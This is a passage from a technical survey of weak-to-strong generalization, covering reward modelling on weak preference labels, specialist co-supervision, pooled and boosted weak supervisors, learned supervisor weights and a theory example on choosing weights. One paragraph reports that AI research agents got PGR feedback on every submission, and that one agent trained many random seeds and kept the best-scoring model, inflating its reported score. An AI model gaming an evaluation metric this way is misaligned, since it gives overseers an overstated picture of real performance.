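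Another check, which takes less compute, is to count, before any preference training, how often the model gives the preferred response a higher average probability per token than the rejected one. If generative fine-tuning raised that share from 52% to 65%, the model would have learned something about preferences directly from the texts. If the share didn't change but weak supervision still worked better afterwards, the more likely explanation would be that fine-tuning had made the concept more prominent.

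Awano and Suzuki suggest another explanation, based on their two-layer network. In their theory, the strong model generates its own training inputs, and how precisely it can learn a feature is limited by the largest of three quantities: two measures of the weak model's error and the share of inputs that belong to other tasks. Generative fine-tuning could reduce that share. If the two errors are 0.02 and 0.03 and the share is 0.08, cutting the share to 0.04 would roughly halve the limit, but cutting it below 0.03 would not lower the limit further.

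They also warn that the extra step could pull features for other tasks towards the target task, which would weaken their guarantee that the model keeps those features. They did not test this interpretation, and it fits OpenAI's experiment only loosely, because the students there trained on a fixed set of comparisons and did not generate their own inputs.

### Reward modelling since 2023

OpenAI's comparison data are private, so later teams have used public datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students on weak preference labels. The supervisor had 1 billion parameters for the Llama students and 1.7 billion for the Qwen students. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three harmlessness. The table shows the students' accuracy gains over their supervisors under direct transfer, in percentage points, averaged over three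 runs.

| Dataset | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen gain | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 0.32 | −3.06 | −0.88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 0.73 | −0.41 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 1.23 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 1.46 | 0.82 | about 10 |
| RAIL | 1.03 | 0.56 | −0.51 | −0.19 |

Students beat their supervisors in nine of the twelve cases, but PGR is nearly useless for comparing the cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen ceiling was less than 0.1 points above the supervisor, so a gain of 0.82 points gave a PGR of about 10.

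Most of the Llama values are far above OpenAI's 10%. The difference in model size doesn't explain this, since OpenAI's PGR almost never exceeded 20% even across small gaps. Part of the reason may be that the Llama models had already learned to follow instructions. That training normally involves predicting many good answers, so the models may have had much of the benefit of generative fine-tuning before the experiment began.

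The confidence loss did better than direct transfer in six of the twelve cases and worse in the other six. This fits OpenAI's earlier finding that the loss did not work on preference data.

Le and colleagues mainly studied how well a student judges responses from a dataset it wasn't trained on. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback beat its supervisor by 5.8 points on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful. On average, students fell 1.0 points short of the ceiling on the dataset they were trained on and 6.4 points short on other datasets. Weak supervision accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The rest remained when students were trained on correct labels, so most of the shortfall comes from moving between datasets.

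Their remedy penalises the student when its activations drift from those of the original model. For the Llama student on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised the gain on familiar data from 1.7 to 3.6 points and the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 to 8.2. It added about 14% to training time in a typical run. Even with the penalty, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

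This penalty holds the features in place, while generative fine-tuning changes them. A developer could still combine the two by doing the generative fine-tuning first and then penalising drift from the resulting model. Le and colleagues did not include generative fine-tuning in their comparison, so its effect on other datasets is unknown.

Anthropic's automated researchers also worked on public preference data, where their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best human-tuned method. Wen and colleagues used comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student that had only been pretrained. Generative fine-tuning was not among the four methods that people tuned, and none of the five agent-designed methods described in detail uses it. It is not a named category of the ideas that the AI agents explored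 either, but the categories are broad, so an agent may have tried it.

The 0.97 has the same weakness as OpenAI's 30–40%, since correct labels guided the choice of model. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. In an extreme case, one agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next one. The best method also did well on mathematics, so it wasn't only fitted to one test set, but 0.97 probably overestimates what it would achieve without the PGR feedback.

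Several of the agents' methods rely on what the student knows before it trains on weak labels. One method prompts the pretrained student to choose the better response, using several wordings and presenting the responses in both orders. It uses the answers to estimate when a weak label is likely to be wrong, then corrects the labels accordingly. This method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models.

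Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, but the gain of half a point was within the noise. The pretrained model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The team suspects the problem was how it measured those preferences, since it only compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". Generative fine-tuning is meant to strengthen this kind of signal, so it would be a natural step to add before the measurement, but the team did not report trying it.

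## Specialist supervisors assigned example by example

*Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) trained a student under several specialist supervisors that each covered only part of the task, and used the student's current prediction to choose which specialist would label each example. Some of the methods that Anthropic's AI agents devised also use the student's own knowledge, but to correct a single supervisor's labels.

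### Why voting and ordinary routing fall short

Majority voting works when most supervisors are right. With specialists, often only one has learned the relevant part of the task. If two others make the same mistake, they outvote it. Averaging the labels with fixed weights has a similar problem, because the relevant specialist gets no more weight on that example than on any other.

Mixture-of-experts models solve this with a router, a small network that learns which expert should handle each input. Developers normally train the router with correct labels, which show which expert's answer was best, but weak-to-strong training has no such labels.

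Choosing a specialist is easier when the input itself shows which one is relevant. For example, a router can learn to tell sketches from photographs without identifying what they depict. If one specialist is accurate on dogs and another on birds, the choice is difficult because the router must roughly identify what is in the picture.

### The algorithm

The procedure starts with direct transfer and then moves to narrower and narrower specialists:

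1. A generalist weak supervisor labels all the examples, and the student trains on its labels.
2. The first group of specialists labels the same examples. For each one, the procedure picks the specialist that best fits the student's current prediction and uses that specialist's label.
3. Two filters drop doubtful labels.
4. The student trains on the remaining labels.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with a larger group of narrower specialists.

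For an input *x* and the student's predicted label *ŷ*, the chosen specialist is

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \; p(z \mid x)\; p(\hat y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the probability that the input belongs to specialist *z*'s field. It can come from a classifier that recognises fields, or be set equal for all specialists. The second is the probability that specialist *z* gives to the student's predicted label. The specialist with the highest product then labels the example.

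Liu and Alahi compare this to expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for problems with two unknowns, each of which would be easy to find if the other were known. Here the unknowns are the correct label and the right specialist. The procedure uses the student's predictions to estimate which specialist is right, then uses that specialist's labels to improve the student. Ordinary EM never worsens the model's fit to the observed data, but this procedure has no such guarantee because it uses the student's guess in place of the correct label, which nobody has observed.

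### An example with three specialists

Suppose three specialists have learned the same set of objects, one from sketches, one from paintings and one from photographs. Each cell in this invented example shows the specialist's label, then the probability it assigns to the student's guess. All three fields count as equally likely.

| Image | Student's guess | Sketch specialist | Painting specialist | Photo specialist | Chosen label |
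|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting of a boat | boat | shoe (0.3) | boat (0.9) | shoe (0.2) | boat |
| Sketch of a wolf | dog | wolf (0.4) | horse (0.1) | cow (0.1) | wolf |
| Sketch of a rake | rake | fence (0.3) | fork (0.1) | chair (0.1) | fence |
| Photo of a fox | dog | dog (0.7) | cat (0.2) | fox (0.1) | dog |

For the boat, a vote would have given "shoe". The student wrongly guesses "dog" for the wolf, but it can still learn from the specialist chosen with that guess. The procedure picks the sketch specialist because it rates "dog" as more plausible than the others do, and the student then trains on that specialist's own label, "wolf".

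The fox is assigned to the wrong specialist. The photo specialist labels it correctly but loses because it gives the student's wrong label a low probability. A classifier that identifies each example's field could prevent this. If it gave the fox probabilities of 0.95 for a photograph, 0.03 for a sketch and 0.02 for a painting, the photo specialist would win with 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, against 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021 for the sketch specialist.

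### Two consistency filters

Sometimes no specialist knows the answer, as with the rake. A common remedy is to discard the labels that disagree most with the student's predictions, but deciding how many to discard requires an estimate of how many are wrong. Liu and Alahi instead train a local student for each specialist, alongside the global student that learns from all of them. A label has to pass two tests:

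- Teacher-student consistency requires the specialist's label to be close to the local student's prediction.
- Local-global consistency requires the local student's prediction to be close to the global student's.

In the experiments, "close" meant agreement within the top three classes. If the local student's three most likely answers for the rake were "rake", "comb" and "brush", the label "fence" would fail the first test. "Wolf" would pass if it came second after "dog". The fox's wrong label would probably pass both tests, since the specialist and the global student agree on "dog".

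### Results on images

The experiments used a larger gap between supervisor and student than OpenAI's AlexNet–DINO baseline. The supervisors were linear classifiers on AlexNet's features, which the team trained for only one pass through the data to keep them weak. The student was a linear classifier on the features of the newer DINOv2 ViT-B/14.

On ImageNet, Liu and Alahi divided the 1,000 classes among 2, then 4, then 8 specialists, so each of the 8 covered 125 classes. The student trained on 40,000 images, with 10,000 for testing. The second dataset, DomainNet, contains the same kinds of object in six styles, including clip art, sketches and paintings. Two specialists covered three styles each, and then six covered one style each. The student trained on 80,000 images, with 20,000 for testing.

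Co-supervised learning with eight specialists and both filters beat a single generalist by more than 15% in PGR on ImageNet. On DomainNet, with six specialists, the gain was 17% with hard labels, which name a single class, and 14% with soft labels. Liu and Alahi don't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points, and they plot the results without listing the values. If the baseline PGR were 40%, for example, a gain of 15 points would raise it to 55%, while a relative gain of 15% would raise it to 46%.

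They also measured assignment separately from filtering. When an oracle with access to the correct labels chose the specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the accuracy of the ImageNet labels by more than 5 points. When the student chose, the increase was about two thirds as large. More accurate labels led to better students, and filtering improved them further in every setting the team tested. On DomainNet, going from two to six specialists helped most when the filters were on.

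Part of the oracle's improvement may have little to do with specialist knowledge. Choosing the right ImageNet specialist narrows the answer from 1,000 classes to 125, and a generalist given the same hint would also do better. In co-supervised learning, the hint comes from the student. A useful control would restrict the generalist's answers to the group of classes that contains the student's guess. If this worked as well as using specialists, the specialists would be unnecessary.

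*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* includes a later test of co-supervised learning on ImageNet, with the original DINO ViT-B/8 as the student. This version picks the label that agrees most with the student's previous predictions, and the description mentions no filters. The supervisors averaged 54.9%, and the ceiling was 74.5%.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
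| Direct transfer | 66.8 | 0.61 |
| Chain with one intermediate model | 65.7 | 0.55 |
| Confidence loss, one supervisor | 68.3 | 0.68 |
| Co-supervised, seven weak models | 68.6 | 0.70 |

The gain over direct transfer is 9 points of PGR, or 14% in relative terms. The confidence loss achieved nearly the same gain with one supervisor, so training seven is hard to justify.

### When the student picks a supervisor that confirms its mistake

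The fox example shows the main danger. The student is first trained on the generalist's labels, so an error by the generalist can determine which specialist's label the student is trained on next. Retraining on that label strengthens the error, which carries into the next round.

When specialists cover separate groups of classes, as on ImageNet, the procedure can correct mistakes within a group, such as one breed of dog for another, but not mistakes between groups. If the student mistakes an albatross for an aeroplane, the bird specialist won't be chosen to label it, because that specialist gives almost no probability to "aeroplane". The label will come from the vehicle specialist instead, and any label it gives will be wrong.

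The filters offer little protection because both compare labels with the predictions of students trained by the same supervisors. Later rounds may still correct some errors. If the student learns from correctly labelled albatrosses in other photographs, it may recognise this one as a bird next time and choose the right specialist.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* warns of the same shortcut in its own method, where the student can favour the weak model most similar to its untrained classifier. The method therefore trains the student first on examples that all the weak models label the same way. Co-supervised learning instead starts from a generalist's labels, then explicitly chooses supervisors by their similarity to the student. Goel and colleagues' earlier finding that students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves is another reason for concern about this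 rule, although it compared whole models and not single examples.

The student's predictions also cannot, even in principle, determine how much to rely on each supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two situations in which the supervisors' answers and the resulting students are identical, but the best weight for the first supervisor is 5/8 in one and 3/8 in the other. Telling them apart requires correct labels. The proof concerns linear students and one set of weights for the whole dataset, so it doesn't directly cover choosing a supervisor for each example.

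Overall accuracy doesn't measure how often the danger materialises. To measure that, researchers could take the test examples on which the student's first guess was wrong and at least one specialist was right, then count how often the procedure chose a specialist with the right label. Liu and Alahi report only that the student captured two thirds of the possible improvement across all examples.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* later compared assignment with plain averaging, using supervisors from different domains for both. The students had to classify wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period. Mean accuracy was 49.4% with averaging and 47.4% with assignment. Assignment did worse only on the wildlife photographs, where its student scored 47.4%, compared with 55.2% for averaging and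 an average of 53.8% for the supervisors themselves. It did better by 1.5 points on the tissue images and 0.4 on the satellite images. Assignment can evidently help when the specialists suit the new data, but when it fails, it can lose much more accuracy than it gains elsewhere.

### What the specialists cost

The counts in the table are for the full procedure, with the student going through every level. They assume that every supervisor labels every image, because the assignment rule compares all the specialists at a level.

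| | Direct transfer, ImageNet | Co-supervised, ImageNet | Co-supervised, DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisors | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Labelling passes | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Labels produced | 40,000 | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Training rounds for the global student | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Local students for the filters | 0 | 14 | 8 |

These experiments needed little extra computation. All the supervisors shared AlexNet's features, so one pass through the network could serve all 15 classifiers, and each student was only a linear layer. With full fine-tuning of a large language model, every additional round would require much more computation. The local students would add less computation than their number suggests if each trained only on its own specialist's examples, because together they would process about as much data as one global student.

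Liu and Alahi justify the approach partly by pointing out that human specialists already exist. But 15 people labelling every example would cost far more than 15 small classifiers, and people rarely attach a probability to every possible answer. If the specialists cover separate classes, the student's guess is enough to identify the right specialist, so only one per level has to label each example. That would cut the ImageNet total from 600,000 labels to 160,000.

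### Specialist assignment in language models

Liu and Alahi tested only image recognition and acknowledged that the method might not carry over to language or reward modelling. The most direct later evidence again comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, which used three weak models per student on text. The Llama and Qwen students classified Amazon reviews by sentiment, with the reviews coming from either familiar or new reviewers. The Meditron students answered questions from American medical exams, while their supervisors had been trained on Indian ones. Scores are percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

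| Student and data | One supervisor | Co-supervised | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, new reviewers | 68.60 | 69.95 | 72.15 |
| Qwen 7B, new reviewers | 67.69 | 67.60 | 70.78 |
| Qwen 14B, new reviewers | 70.97 | 70.98 | 75.66 |
| Llama 8B, familiar reviewers | 70.23 | 69.97 | 71.33 |
| Qwen 7B, familiar reviewers | 68.61 | 68.56 | 69.42 |
| Meditron 7B, medical exams | 26.00 | 25.30 | 27.60 |
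| Meditron 70B, medical exams | 27.57 | 25.22 | 36.37 |

Only the first student clearly benefited, but the conditions were unfavourable. Supervisors trained on reviews from different groups of reviewers learn much the same task, so they are hardly specialists. The medical supervisors scored 25.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. These results show that assignment doesn't automatically help, but they don't test it with language models that have distinct skills.

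Developers do use such models as teachers in on-policy distillation, usually with a fixed rule for choosing between them. *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (2026), for example, describes a predefined map that sends each prompt to one specialist. *MOPD-Router* (2026) chooses teachers anew at every token, from a pool of three 4-billion-parameter models trained in mathematics, coding and following instructions. The team trained a student of the same size on prompts without subject labels and averaged its scores on nine benchmarks:

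| How the method weights the teachers at each token | Average score |
|---|---|
| Equally | 47.9 |
| By the teacher's confidence | 48.1 |
| By disagreement with the student, among tokens both consider likely | 50.3 |
| By whether the correction matches what the teacher learned in its special training | 53.8 |

Favouring teachers that disagree with the student worked better than treating all teachers alike, whereas Liu and Alahi's rule favours teachers that agree with the student. But the teachers here were at least as capable as the student in their own subjects. When a weak supervisor disagrees with a strong student, the supervisor is more likely than the student to be wrong.

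The method most similar to the agreement rule comes from Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. They collected answers from several large models and trained the student on whichever answer it already assigned the highest probability. With Llama 3.1 8B as the student, this method averaged 41.5% on coding and mathematics, compared with 38.8% when all the answers came from the strongest teacher, a 405-billion-parameter model. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) also selects answers to suit the student. Both teams first checked that the candidate answers were correct, which Zhang and colleagues did in their controlled experiment. This check stops a student that prefers familiar answers from choosing one that confirms its mistake, but weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where nobody can check the answers.

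## Pooling weak supervisors and choosing their weights

Pooling combines the labels of several supervisors, whereas specialist assignment takes each label from a single supervisor. Combining labels can cancel the mistakes that the supervisors don't share. Suppose three supervisors each answer yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as one supervisor alone.

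Real supervisors' mistakes are partly correlated. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five small models from different families to judge answers to science questions. The models were right 69–73% of the time, and any two of them agreed on about 75% of the questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only about 59%. At 75% agreement, two supervisors are both wrong on roughly 16% of the questions, twice the rate expected by chance. The team nevertheless considers 75% low and takes it as a sign that the models complement each other.

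### Agreement between two teachers

The simplest way to use a second supervisor is to keep only the labels that both supervisors agree on. *Trust Functions* includes this as a baseline for its own filter. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five multiple-choice benchmarks, with the same number of training examples in each case.

| Student | Before training | Random labels | Labels on which two teachers agree | Correct labels |
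|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 87.0 |

Selecting questions on which two weak models agreed helped the larger OLMo students but hurt the larger Qwen ones, probably because it removes wrong labels but also favours easier questions. OLMo2-13B gained only 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points from random labels, so wrong labels were probably limiting its gain. Qwen3-14B gained 6.6 of a possible 7.6 points from random labels, so easier questions could reduce its gain more.

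### Averaging and the Bayesian version

Unlike filtering, which discards every example on which the supervisors disagree, averaging keeps all examples. It computes the student's loss against each supervisor's label and trains the student to minimise a weighted sum of these losses. Cui and colleagues set the weights by hand and compared this approach with a Bayesian method in which the student also learns how certain its predictions should be.

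The student produces a positive number α for each possible answer. Its probability for answer *k* is α*ₖ* divided by the total, α₀. With two answers, the pairs (4, 1) and (40, 10) both give the first answer a probability of 80%, but the larger total expresses more certainty. If a supervisor chose answer *k*, the main part of the loss is

$$\log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_k$$

This equals the ordinary loss for a probability of α*ₖ*/α₀, so it does not depend on the total. The difference comes from a second term, which penalises certainty in answers the supervisor did not choose. The supervisors' own probabilities determine how much each possible answer counts.

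The student was Qwen-7B, which scored 89.8% when trained on correct labels. For pooled supervision, the PGR is an average over the individual supervisors.

| Supervision | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with confidence loss | PGR with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B alone | 80.7 | 84.1 | 0.71 |
| Three supervisors, averaged | 81.6 | 83.1 | 0.66 |
| Three supervisors, Bayesian | 81.9 | 85.0 | 0.76 |
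| Five supervisors, averaged | 83.2 | 85.3 | 0.75 |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 83.1 | 86.6 | 0.83 |

With the confidence loss, averaging three supervisors did worse than using one of them, OPT-1.3B, alone. The Bayesian method's advantage over averaging depends on the confidence loss, since the two were almost equal without it. Even its 1.3-point lead with five supervisors is modest for a test of 1,000 questions, although it appeared in all three training runs.

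The team then tried pooling on a text-generation task, extracting details such as restaurant names from spoken requests. Models from different families split words into different tokens, so the team multiplied each supervisor's token probabilities to get a probability for the whole word, then divided that among the student's tokens. The Bayesian method reached a PGR of 0.67 with five supervisors, compared with 0.61 for the best averaged version. A third method let the supervisors jointly choose one answer for the student to copy. Its PGR fell from 0.44 with three supervisors to 0.09 with five, perhaps because one of the two new supervisors was a poor teacher.

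*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* later reimplemented the Bayesian method. On text, the supervisors differed mainly in their random seeds, and the students scored below them in all seven comparisons. But the method beat plain averaging with image supervisors that had different architectures or training data. It may need more varied supervisors, or the new implementation may have suited text poorly.

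### Boosting supervisors on each other's mistakes

Supervisors don't have to differ by luck. Boosting trains them one after another, each concentrating on what the previous ones got wrong. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted AdaBoost, a classic boosting method for yes-or-no classifiers, to language models. They trained the supervisors on questions with correct answers as follows:

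1. Every token in the correct answers starts with the same weight.
2. The procedure draws tokens at random according to their weights and trains a copy of the small model on them. The model reads whole answers but learns only from the drawn tokens.
3. It measures the new model's error ε, the weighted share of tokens that the model predicts wrongly. If ε is no lower than the error of the original pretrained model, ε₀, boosting stops.
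4. The new model receives a vote, α, based on its error.
5. The weight of each token it got wrong is multiplied by *e*^α, all the weights are rescaled, and the next model is trained.

The vote is

$$\alpha = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{\varepsilon_0}{1-\varepsilon_0}$$

If ε₀ is 0.8 and the first supervisor has an error of 0.4, its vote has a weight of log 6, or about 1.79. The tokens it got wrong then get six times their previous weight, which raises their share of the total from 40% to 80%. This share always rises to ε₀, so if the pretrained model is very poor at the task, the next supervisor trains almost entirely on the tokens its predecessor got wrong.

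To label a new question, the supervisors generate one answer together. At each position, the procedure multiplies every supervisor's token probabilities by its vote, adds the results and rescales the sum. Suppose a second supervisor has a vote of 0.98. The first gives token B a probability of 0.3 and token C 0.6, while the second gives them 0.8 and 0.1. The pooled probabilities are 0.48 for B and 0.42 for C, so B is more likely even though the first supervisor has the larger vote and gives C a higher probability. All the supervisors then continue from the chosen token. For multiple-choice questions, the label is the option that best matches the generated answer.

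The next table gives percentage accuracy on science questions (ARC), questions about cause and effect (QuaRTz) and mathematics. In the rows marked "hard", the supervisors trained on easy questions and then labelled hard ones. Both PGR columns are calculated from the published scores and use the single supervisor's score as the baseline, so they measure progress across the same gap.

| Pair and task | Single supervisor | Boosted supervisors | Student of single | Student of boosted | Ceiling | PGR, single | PGR, boosted |
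|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B → 7B, ARC | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 3B → 7B, QuaRTz | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 3B → 7B, mathematics | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 3B → 7B, hard ARC | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 3B → 7B, hard QuaRTz | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
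| Pythia 410M → 2.8B, QuaRTz | 58.3 | 59.2 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 73.4 | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 1B → 2.8B, QuaRTz | 62.1 | 62.8 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 73.3 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Pythia 1.4B → 2.8B, QuaRTz | 69.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 73.8 | −0.41 | −0.17 |

The Qwen results look far better than the Pythia ones partly because the Qwen students also trained on the supervisors' correctly labelled questions. Training on those questions alone brought the 7-billion-parameter student to 56.0% on ARC, 83.5% on QuaRTz and 62.9% in mathematics. Adding a single supervisor's labels for the other half of the data raised these scores by 0.7, 1.5 and 0.0 points. Adding the boosted supervisors' labels instead raised them by 2.7, 4.6 and 2.1 points. Boosting therefore made the weak labels much more useful, but a PGR near 0.9 overstates the weak labels' own contribution.

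The Pythia students in the table trained only on weak labels. In the last row, boosting improved both the supervisors and the student, but the student still scored below its supervisors. With the boosted supervisors' score as the baseline, the student's PGR is −0.56, which is worse than before boosting.

Better supervisors did not always produce better students. On hard ARC questions, boosting raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B's labels from 32.5% to 33.2%, but the 2.8-billion-parameter student stayed at 23.8%. This is a weak test because even the ceiling was only 25.5%, about the same as guessing among four options. The results on a set of yes-or-no science questions are clearer. When supervisors were trained on easy questions and then labelled hard ones, boosting made them more accurate, but transfer did not improve for pairs with the smallest GPT-2 model or for pairs with GPT-2 XL or larger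 models.

The opposite also happened on hard QuaRTz questions, where boosting lowered the accuracy of Pythia-1B's labels from 54.3% to 53.4%, yet the 2.8-billion-parameter student improved from 58.1% to 59.4%. The difference between the students is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain it.

It is also unclear how much weighting the votes helps. When Agrawal and colleagues gave five Qwen supervisors equal votes, the pool was mostly no better than one supervisor, and on QuaRTz the 3-billion-parameter pool fell from 81.3% to 76.0%. But that comparison always used five supervisors, while the main method chose the number on a validation set. In the Pythia experiments, the published vote weights all lie between 8.6 and 11.7, so the supervisors in each pool probably counted almost equally. Choosing the right number of supervisors may have mattered as much as weighting their votes.

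### Learning the weights during training

Boosting needs correct labels to weight each supervisor's vote, but RAVEN, the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, learns one weight per supervisor without them. It is designed for cases where supervisors label data unlike their training data and some are much more accurate than others.

Training begins with equal weights and only the examples that all the supervisors label the same way. This phase lasts for between a tenth and half of training. RAVEN then uses all the examples and updates the student and the weights in turn. For the image tasks, the loss is a weighted sum with one cost per supervisor:

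$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \theta_i C_i, \qquad C_i = -\,\text{average of} \sum_k p_i(k)\,\log s(k)$$

Here θ*ᵢ* is supervisor *i*'s weight, *pᵢ*(*k*) is the probability it gives to class *k*, and *s*(*k*) is the student's probability. The weights must add up to 1. Since the loss is linear in the weights, each update of them favours the supervisor with the lowest individual loss, and if the student were held fixed, giving that supervisor all the weight would minimise the total loss.

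The cost is lower for supervisors that agree with the student, but also for more confident ones. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, a supervisor that gives it 0.9 has a cost of 0.36 and one that gives it 0.7 has a cost of 0.64, although both differ from the student by 0.1. An overconfident supervisor could therefore gain too much weight.

The student first learns from the supervisors' average, so the rule works if the best supervisor is close to the consensus. The paper's theory assumes this. RAVEN failed to identify the best supervisor more often when the supervisors' accuracy varied more. On wildlife photographs, the standard deviation of their accuracy averaged 9.8 points in the runs where RAVEN failed and 7.1 in the runs where it identified the best supervisor. On tissue images, the figures were 6.9 and 3.4.

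The following results are averages across wildlife, tissue and satellite images unlike those the supervisors had trained on. Each pool consisted of three supervisors with different random seeds.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 46.8 | 0.02 |
| Equal weights | 49.8 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights, starting on easy examples | 50.5 | 0.11 |
| Learned weights, no easy start | 51.4 | 0.14 |
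| Learned weights, starting on easy examples | 52.0 | 0.16 |

Learned weights helped more than the easy start, but the students recovered only a sixth of the gap. Training on the best single supervisor, which the team identified using correct labels, reached 51.7% accuracy. Most of RAVEN's benefit may therefore come from finding that supervisor. Giving each supervisor a separate weight for every example, which is closer to specialist assignment, lowered accuracy to 50.1%, probably because so many weights are hard to learn.

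When the supervisors had trained on different data, such as photographs from different camera locations, RAVEN's learned weights reached 51.2% accuracy (PGR 0.10), compared with 50.1% (0.08) for the Bayesian method and 49.4% (0.05) for equal weights. RAVEN's lead over the Bayesian method is 35% in relative terms, not the 24% given in the paper's text, but the difference in accuracy is about one percentage point. The two methods tied on the wildlife photographs.

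The gains were clearer on Amazon reviews from new reviewers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 68.5% with equal weights and 71.1% with learned ones, close to its ceiling of 72.2%. With familiar reviewers, learned weights improved the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

RAVEN also helped in a test with preference data, where reward models trained to judge helpfulness supervised a student on harmlessness. GPT-4o compared the student's answers with reference answers. The student won 61.4% of the comparisons when trained with one supervisor, 62.7% when supervisors were pooled with equal weights, and 64.0% when the weights were learned. A student trained on correct preferences won 67.0%. This is encouraging because plain weak supervision has often done poorly on preference data, but the supervisors were small models of a single type.

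### Errors the student inherits

Boosting weights supervisors by their accuracy, and RAVEN is judged partly by whether it finds the most accurate one. In the mathematics chain, however, accuracy poorly predicted how well a model taught, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that it can also be the wrong basis for choosing weights.

The paper's linear student copies only the part of an error that it can represent. When it learns from a weighted average of several supervisors' labels, with weights *w* that add up to 1, its squared error is

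$$\text{student's error} = A + \sum_{j,k} w_j w_k \Gamma_{jk}$$

The floor *A*, the error left even with correct labels, does not depend on the weights. Γ*ⱼₖ* is the average product of the representable parts of supervisor *j*'s and supervisor *k*'s errors. When *j* and *k* are the same, it measures how much error the student would inherit from that supervisor alone. When they differ, a negative value means the errors the student inherits from them tend to cancel.

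Suppose supervisor 1 has a squared error of 1, all of which the student can represent. Supervisor 2 has a squared error of 9.01, of which the student can represent only 0.01, and the two errors are unrelated. The most accurate pooled labels give supervisor 1 a weight of 0.90, which leaves the student with an error of 0.81 above the floor. The best weights for the student give supervisor 1 only 0.01 and leave an error of 0.01 above the floor, about 80 times smaller. The paper proves that this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

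### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

The inherited errors depend on the correct answers, so unlabelled data alone is not enough to find the best weights. The paper illustrates this with its example of two indistinguishable worlds, which was also an argument against letting the student choose its specialists.

Each example consists of three independent coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The two supervisors give the labels

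$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The two worlds differ only in the correct answer, which is ½*u* + *v* in the first and −½*u* − *v* in the second.

If supervisor 1 has weight *w*, the student learns everything in the pooled label except *v*:

$$w(2u+z) + (1-w)(-2u+z) = (4w-2)\,u + z$$

The coefficient of *u* should be ½ in the first world, so 4*w* − 2 = ½ and *w* = 5/8. It should be −½ in the second, so *w* = 3/8. The best weights are therefore (5/8, 3/8) in the first world and (3/8, 5/8) in the second.

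With the right weights, the student's squared error is 2. One unit comes from *v*, which it cannot use, and one from *z*, which both supervisors wrongly include. Equal weights give an error of 2.25, and the weights for the other world give 3. No method that uses only the unlabelled examples and the supervisors' answers can guarantee less than 2.25 on average in both worlds, however much data it has.

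Which supervisor is useful on its own also depends on the world. In the first world, supervisor 1 has an error of 3.25 and its student does worse, with an error of 4.25. Supervisor 2 has an error of 11.25 and its student does better, with an error of 8.25. In the second world, the two supervisors swap roles.

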